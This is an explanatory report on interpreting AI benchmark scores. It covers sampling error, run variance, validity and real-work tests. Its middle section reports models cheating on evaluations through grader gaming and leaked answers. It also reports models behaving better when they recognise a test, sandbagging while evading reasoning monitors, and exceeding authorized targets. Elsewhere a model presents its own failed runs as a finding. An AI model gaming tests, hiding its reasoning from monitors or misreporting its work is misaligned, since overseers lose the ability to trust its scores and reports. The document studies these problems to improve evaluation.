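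If the questions are independent, their variances add up to *n* × p(1 − p) for *n* questions. The score is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². That leaves p(1 − p)/*n*, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond, a much-quoted selection of the expert-written GPQA science questions, has 198 questions. A year's AIME, the mathematics contest, has 30.

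| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With the usual 95% margin of two standard errors, a model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 86% to 94% on questions of that kind. For a model that solves 21 of 30 AIME problems, the range is about 54% to 86%, which is too wide to be much use for judging its mathematical ability.

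The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves all 30 problems. But a model with a true accuracy of 90.5% would solve all 30 about once in 20 tests, so a model with a perfect AIME score could still fail nearly one problem in ten on average.

### Running the test again

Reasoning models' scores also vary between runs on the same questions, because the models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Lambert says they need a temperature above 0 for their best scores, and the instructions for one Qwen model warn users against always taking the most probable token.

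The developers of Olmo 3 measured this by running 14 models three times each. Lambert gives the standard deviation between runs:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 points |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench, a programming test, average of 10 attempts | 0.29 |
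| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.22 |

The standard deviation for AIME is only 0.54 points because each score averages 32 attempts. Averaging *k* independent attempts divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so with one attempt at each AIME problem it would have been about 3 points (0.54 × √32). The same calculation gives about 0.9 points for LiveCodeBench, and Lambert confirms that the benchmark was among the noisier tests until the team began running it ten times.

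Lambert's rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements is noise. These measurements suggest that the threshold should depend on the benchmark. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of a single run, which comes to 2.1 points on GPQA and 0.3 on MMLU. Rerunning the same model could therefore occasionally produce a 4-point gap on GPQA. A one-point gap on MMLU would need another explanation, which could easily be a difference in prompts.

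Repeated runs can't make up for a small number of questions. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its expected score is 70%. Only its results on the last group can change between runs, so the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions in general, the score from one run has a standard error of 3.3 points, because it also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

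| | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation if someone reruns the same questions | 1.6 points | 0.5 |
| Standard error for questions of this kind | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Ten runs remove most of the error from variation between runs, but little of the error from the choice of test items. A published margin of error based only on repeated runs will therefore look narrow, but it covers only the model's performance on those 198 items.

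Lambert thinks agents' scores may vary more than any of these, and agent tests are also the most expensive to repeat. Florian Brand, whose work on agent tests Lambert draws on, estimates that a thorough run of a modern set of agent benchmarks costs more than $100,000. Ten runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort would cost about $260,000 on the Standard harness.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

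When two models answer the same questions, their scores share much of the same luck. An unusually hard selection lowers both. A paired comparison removes this shared part by looking only at the questions on which the models disagree. Let *a* be the number that only model A gets right and *b* the number that only model B gets right. A's lead, as a share of *n* questions, is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

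√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

Questions that both models pass or both fail add nothing to the lead, and they affect its uncertainty only by counting toward *n*. The more alike two models are in what they can do, the smaller the lead that a paired comparison can detect. But this comparison requires each model's result on every question, and developers often publish only the totals.

Related questions work in the opposite direction. The formulas assume that each question is a fresh test, but five questions about one passage partly test whether the model understood that passage. If questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the variance grows by a factor of

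1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five questions and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the factor is 3, so 1,000 questions give about as much information as 333 independent ones. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 software projects, so a model that happens to be strong on one large project can gain on many tasks at once.

ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. Each game has several levels, and a player must complete each level to reach the next, so the natural unit is the game. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 hidden games. For a score of 70% on 55 games, the standard error can be as high as 6 points. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points on the Standard harness, but on the same worst-case assumption, and without pairing the two models' results by game, the 95% margin on that lead would be about 16 points. The true margin is probably narrower, because many games will have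 been easy or hard for both models, but the lead is still less secure than it looks.

### When does a 3-point lead mean something?

Suppose model A scores 83% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and a reader has only the two totals, the standard error of the lead is

√(0.83 × 0.17/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000) = 0.017

or 1.7 points. The 95% margin is 3.4 points, so a lead of 3 could be luck.

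Now suppose the testers publish every answer. Of the 100 questions that only one model got right, A got 65 and B got 35. The paired standard error is √(100 − 30²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.0 point, so the margin of error shrinks to 2.0 points. The same 3-point lead is now fairly strong evidence that A is better at questions of this kind.

Other versions of the test would give a different verdict on the same two scores:

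| Test | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right | 95% margin | Is a 3-point lead convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate questions, models fail on similar ones | 65 | 35 | 2.0 points | Yes |
| 1,000 separate questions, models fail on different ones | 165 | 135 | 3.4 | No |
| 1,000 questions in groups of five, correlation of 0.5 | 65 | 35 | 3.4 | No |
| 200 separate questions | 13 | 7 | 4.4 | No |

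Even in the top row, the arithmetic rules out luck but not differences in test setup. If A ran in its developer's own harness with an hour for each task, while B ran in a generic one with 15 minutes, the harness or the extra time may explain A's lead. The testers could find out by running B under A's conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2, longer time limits alone raised scores by at least twice A's lead.

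## What does a score mean when the model breaks the rules or knows it is being tested?

A margin of error accounts for luck, but not for a model passing a task without doing it. Agents can sometimes do this because the tools they need for a task can also let them bypass it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. A pass obtained this way is not good evidence that the model has the skill being tested.

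This definition does not depend on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. A pass means less than it seems to whether the model interpreted a vague instruction generously or ignored a clear ban. NIST's *Background* to the report adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions.

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model comes across information during the test that reveals the solution and that it wouldn't have in real work, such as a published answer. This can happen even on a benchmark written after the model's training ended, because the answer doesn't have to be in the training data. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic check without doing what the task asks.

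CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for both:

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of all runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles from competitions | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version), attacks on known security flaws | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

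There were too many records for people to read. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models reviewed each transcript, the full record of what the tested model wrote and did. The reviewers had a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each rated its confidence that the model had cheated from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counted as a detection. People then checked every detection in which cheating had led to a pass. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover cases the reviewers had missed, so the figures are lower bounds.

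A small average can hide a larger effect on one model. On SWE-bench Verified, all the grader gaming CAISI found came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks that way and so gained one percentage point. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench is a share of all runs, not of passes. If the models had passed 20% of their runs, almost a quarter of those passes would have been false. But CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few, so repairing those tasks would probably remove most of the problem.

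### Attempts and successes

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret answer to a puzzle instead of solving it, and none guessed right. A failed attempt doesn't change the score, but it is evidence about how the model behaves.

In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that every model AISI had checked in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The rate of attempts was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). These rates are lower bounds too. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge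 no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results. A model can therefore try to cheat in one run out of seven and still have a sound score, so AISI's rates shouldn't be compared with CAISI's.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter more, but it had only five models to compare. NIST cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally did cheat more. The researchers made the tasks impossible to pass without cheating, so the results reflect how good models are at finding loopholes as well as how willing they are to use them.

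### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, cheating ruined a well-known measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, publishes a figure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the figure as a way to express a model's ability in human terms.

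METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

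A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on its usual harness. The same runs gave three very different horizons:

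| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of the three was a robust measurement of what the model could do. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI, so its own test contributed little.

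The results are so far apart because they depend on very few tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Reclassifying a few runs on long tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

In an invented example, a model makes 30 runs on 16-hour tasks. It passes six and fails nine without cheating, and it cheats in the other 15. With b fixed at 1, the formula rearranges to h = 16 × P/(1 − P).

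| Cheating runs count as | Pass rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6/30 = 20% | 4 hours |
| Nothing | 6/15 = 40% | 10.7 hours |
| Successes | 21/30 = 70% | 37 hours |

The counting rule changes the result by a factor of nine, although the model behaved the same way in all three rows. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor was at least 24. Leaving out the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

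Time horizons are rough figures even when the model follows the rules. In January 2026, METR put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the best models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend is steadier than any one model's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

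METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The additions should help with the suite's shortage of long tasks, but they don't settle how to score a run in which the model cheats.

### How should a cheating run count?

Counting cheating as a failure suits a reader who wants to know what the model will deliver. Someone who asked for working code doesn't have it if the code only passes the tests. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. The figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

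Leaving out runs in which the model cheated probably makes the estimate too high. A model probably cheats more often when honest work isn't succeeding, so the remaining runs contain too many of the tasks it finds easy. Leaving the runs out would be fair if cheating, like a server crash, had nothing to do with how hard the task was.

There are some reasons to count cheats as successes. Finding an unplanned route takes some ability, and someone assessing how much damage an agent could do may care more about results than rules. Some rules are also vague enough for the unplanned route to be legitimate. But finding a leaked answer to a very long task takes far less skill than doing the task, so the 270-hour figure reflects the security of METR's test suite more than the model's ability at software engineering.

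METR's standard rule is the best of these for a headline figure, provided the tester also publishes how many runs the rule affected. The choice of rule hardly matters if the others give a similar answer, but if they differ by a factor of 24, the tester needs new runs with the loopholes closed. METR believes the harness prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how much a model cheats, so even the 11.3 hours may partly reflect METR's own instructions.

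### When the model recognizes the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness or test awareness. If it behaves better as a result, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Unlike cheating, which can leave traces in the transcript, this change in behavior may leave none.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects capability scores and behavior scores differently. A capability score measures what a model can do, and a model that recognizes a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. Awareness can distort the score if the model holds back, or if it works out what the grader wants and supplies that instead. A behavior score measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it exceeds its permissions. Testers want this score to reflect how the model acts when nobody is testing it, so awareness of the test undermines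 the score directly.

The measured rate is an average over the runs that the model recognizes and the runs that it doesn't:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

where a is the share of runs it recognizes. Suppose a model breaks rules in 5% of the runs it recognizes as tests and 30% of the others. If it recognizes 40% of them, the measured rate is 20%. If its successor recognizes 90% and is otherwise identical, the rate drops to 7.5%, while users who never trigger its suspicion still see 30%.

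peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an effect of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have acted as a reminder to behave well, which would lower the rate even in a model that had suspected a test all along.

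Awareness is hard to measure because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Researchers usually count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures are based on different tests and different signs of awareness, so they don't show which model is more suspicious.

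A drop in how often a model mentions being tested does not by itself show that it notices tests less often. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, according to OpenAI, the newer model may have been either worse at spotting tests or better at keeping quiet about them.

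OpenAI reports that in a test that gives the model a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the evidence of test awareness. It also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The two tests cover different behavior, but the halving is probably the safer guide to how much better Astra behaves in ordinary work, because everyday tasks should look less like a test than a difficult or impossible task does.

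In 2025, Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had clearly voiced awareness of being tested in all three, and that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations of that sort.

### Doing badly on purpose

A model that recognizes a test could also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most in tests of dangerous skills, where a low score can justify weaker safeguards.

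OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform while evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and it did so undetected. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings don't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, but they weaken the main argument that it doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief from IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) comes from reading models' reasoning. For now, a low score from a model of this class shows only the minimum it can do, and monitoring its reasoning can't guarantee that it tried.

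### What testers can do

Some cheating disappears when testers write better instructions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's own prompts had left out rules it cared about and contained others that were too broad. CAISI now aims to state all the rules it will enforce and no others. It also runs coding tests offline and restricts internet access in cybersecurity tests. Blocking access can deprive a model of legitimate help, such as documentation, so the right setting depends on the task. Stricter rules make capability scores easier to compare, but they make the test less informative about how the model behaves for a user who gives vague instructions and relies on it to infer what they meant.

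If a benchmark's rules aren't enforced, models that break them gain an advantage. CAISI suggests grading rule violations separately, with a model judge that fails any run in which it finds one. The judge needs to see the whole transcript, because asking the tested model isn't enough. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong in less than half of cases, and their reasoning often didn't mention it. Human reviewers can be misled too. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misstated which numbers its code used.

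Publishing transcripts lets outsiders repeat the review. CAISI discovered only by reading other testers' transcripts that it had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they had not.

Testers have also begun to publish cheating rates as scores. A tracker launched in December 2026 by the safety company Gray Swan puts agents through 25 scenarios where a shortcut is possible, and runs each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so an unreviewed agent score is less trustworthy for Gemini 3.8 Flash than for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a cheating rate is itself a behavior score, so it can fall when a model knows it is being tested. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future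 models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

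## Does a score predict performance outside the test?

A benchmark score can mislead someone who wants to know how well a model will do a job, even if the score was obtained fairly, the answer key is right and the margin of error is small. The test may measure something other than the ability in its name, which is a failure of construct validity. Or it may measure that ability under conditions so unlike the job's that the result doesn't carry over. This is a failure of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other tasks, users and settings.

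A test can measure something accurately without predicting performance elsewhere, or the reverse. A written chemistry exam may fairly measure what students know but poorly predict who will be careful in a laboratory. A Latin exam may predict success at law school without measuring any legal ability.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes criteria that testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from constructs that they can't, such as intelligence. A good arithmetic score is strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent. The guide's main example of inflated claims involves GPQA, the set of expert-written science questions.

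### From 87% on GPQA to "graduate-level reasoning"

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 87% on GPQA Diamond and concludes that the model has graduate-level reasoning. That conclusion depends on five inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Inference | What could be wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model got 87% of these 198 questions right | A faulty answer key, or the best of several runs | The test setup and the result on every question |
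| It would do about as well on new questions of this kind | Luck, or leaked questions | A margin of error and a test on fresh questions |
| It does as well as a graduate | The people in the comparison had less time, or worked outside their field | People's scores on the same questions, with their background and conditions |
| It finds the answers by reasoning | Recall, or ruling out unlikely options | Versions without options, and versions with changed facts |
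| It reasons this well in general | A strength limited to short questions in three sciences | Tests in other subjects and formats, and real graduate work |

The margin of error is about 5 points either way. Decent evidence also supports the comparison with graduates. GPQA reports that people who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were working toward one, averaged 65% on the full question set.

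The last two inferences are much harder to support. A model may recall the answer to a physics question from a textbook, while a student has to work it out. Graduate work also includes choosing a problem, designing an experiment and noticing that an instrument has drifted, and a four-option question tests none of these. The developer could fairly say that its model answers difficult multiple-choice science questions better than specialists did, which is impressive and useful to know, but is still a claim about a criterion.

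### Can benchmarks tell reasoning from knowledge?

If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities and benchmarks measure them separately, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 instruction-tuned models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably because of output formatting, then compared the rankings on the rest.

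Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as well as scores within each group agreed with each other. On individual questions, a single ability estimated for each model predicted its right and wrong answers on both kinds of benchmark about as well as two separate abilities did. Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities that rise together because larger models may be better at everything, just as children's height and reading ability both rise with age. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. Still, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is little evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

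A benchmark's scoring format predicted how it ranked models better than the concept it was supposed to measure did. In a regression on the similarity between pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a scoring format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. For example, the rankings from one multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests were more similar to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written replies.

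Model rankings were less consistent across safety benchmarks. Different tests of bias, or of refusal, often had correlations near or below zero. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since "bias" covers many things. The bias benchmark BBQ is a clearer failure. Its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its published bias score by making its model better at reading comprehension.

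### The review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, then answered 21 questions about each one.

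- **Definitions.** 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.
- **Sampling.** 12.3% chose their questions purely because they were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
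- **Statistics.** 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models.
- **Validity.** 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

Several of these answers depend on judgment. When two reviewers separately coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including many of the benchmarks now quoted most.

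Questions chosen for convenience can bias a benchmark result even if each one is sound. The AIME, a math contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it handles the awkward numbers in an engineer's spreadsheet.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks. Builders should define the ability they want to test, measure nothing else along with it, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors models make, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues demonstrate the list on GSM8K, which they find generally valid as a test of grade-school math. But its problems also require careful reading and correct arithmetic, so a wrong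 answer doesn't necessarily mean bad reasoning. They suggest scoring a mathematical expression instead of a final number, which would remove the arithmetic. They also call for greater clarity when people extend a GSM8K score to claims about logical reasoning.

### Test results and real software work

A direct way to check external validity is to compare scores with results on real work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Models at the time already scored respectably on software benchmarks.

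The trial measured how much a model helps a skilled person who has to explain the task to it and check its work, which those benchmarks leave out. The 19% figure is out of date because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed. METR's February 2026 follow-up pointed toward a speedup, but METR didn't trust the estimate of its size because many programmers were no longer willing to do certain tasks without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helps most.

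Passing a benchmark's tests is also easier than satisfying the people who maintain the code. In another METR study, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, some for poor code quality and some because the fix didn't work properly or broke other code. The models couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The newest of them dated from late 2025, so the figure for current models may be much better. The defects that OpenAI found in SWE-bench lowered scores, but the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers means that the same scores could also overstate a model's ability.

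### Two benchmarks of real work that disagreed

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks that more closely resemble real work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the time. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), performance had more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, models about a year apart. By March 2026, OpenAI reported wins or ties on 83% of tasks for GPT-5.4.

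The Remote Labor Index, which appeared a few weeks after GDPval, produced very different results. Its 240 projects are real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Scale AI, which helped build the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as cut-off videos or empty folders.

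Both benchmarks use real work, but they sample different parts of it. GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start and asks for one finished product, often a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects in the other benchmark may involve several professional programs and many files that have to fit together. In late 2025, a buyer who saw only the GDPval results would have thought that AI was about to match professionals, while a buyer who saw only the freelance results would have thought it was far from doing so.

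Scores on the index have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 18 projects, more than chance would easily explain. But part of the rise since launch comes from changes to the test setup. The testers switched to stronger harnesses and added a second agent that critiques the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. They also gave Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50.

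The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with a model. It tuned the judge so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture didn't match the 3D model, but only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. The judge still ranked the models almost exactly as people did, so it was useful for comparing models but not for estimating how many projects a client would accept.

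Any figure for "real work" also depends on which work the testers chose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Its benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where the researchers expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection suits readers who want to follow the most advanced models, but GDPval's is more useful for learning about ordinary office jobs.

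### What Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, data center research and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

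That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Every one of the results would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. If a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Some of the mistakes were also serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

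The result depends heavily on the standard used to judge the work. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study in which models of late 2025 reached a grade of 7, good enough to use without edits, on about 65% of tasks. At the higher grade of 9, or "superior", the chance of success never passed 50% at any task length. MIT's 65% isn't comparable to Epoch AI's, because MIT counted acceptable tasks, while Epoch AI counted requirements met within tasks that all fell short overall.

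Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The exercise has too few tasks to settle which of the leading models is better, and it covers only one small research organization's work. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch AI has partly automated that step, so an average over the remaining tasks understates how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do.

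### Reweighting the questions

A benchmark normally counts every question equally, but some questions may predict users' preferences better than others. Suppose model A answers only questions 1 and 2 correctly, and model B answers only question 3 correctly. A scores 2 and B scores 1. If users prefer B, and the same pattern holds across many models, weighting the questions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 would reflect that preference, with B scoring 0.9 and A scoring 0.4.

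Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether such weights can be learned. They took the answers of 4,364 open models to 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Each model's new score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where x is the model's result on a question and w is the question's weight. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, training reduces

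log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

which is large when the scores put the pair in the wrong order. They learned the weights from smaller models and then ranked models with 70 billion parameters or more that the training had not included.

With equal weights, the benchmarks ranked 54.2% of pairs of these large models in the preferred order for helpfulness, compared with 50% expected by chance. Learned weights raised this to 77.8%, and raised the figure for honesty from 55.9% to 77.4%. The individual answers evidently contained information about the preferred ranking that was lost in the plain average.

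The method added little when the target changed. The preferences came from reward models, not directly from users. When Gutierrez and colleagues used a different reward model for helpfulness, the learned weights got 62.0% of pairs right, while picking the single most relevant test got 62.1%. They conclude that reweighting can help only if the benchmark already has some relation to the goal. For example, if a model's politeness to customers has nothing to do with which science questions it gets right, reweighting those questions won't help identify the polite models.

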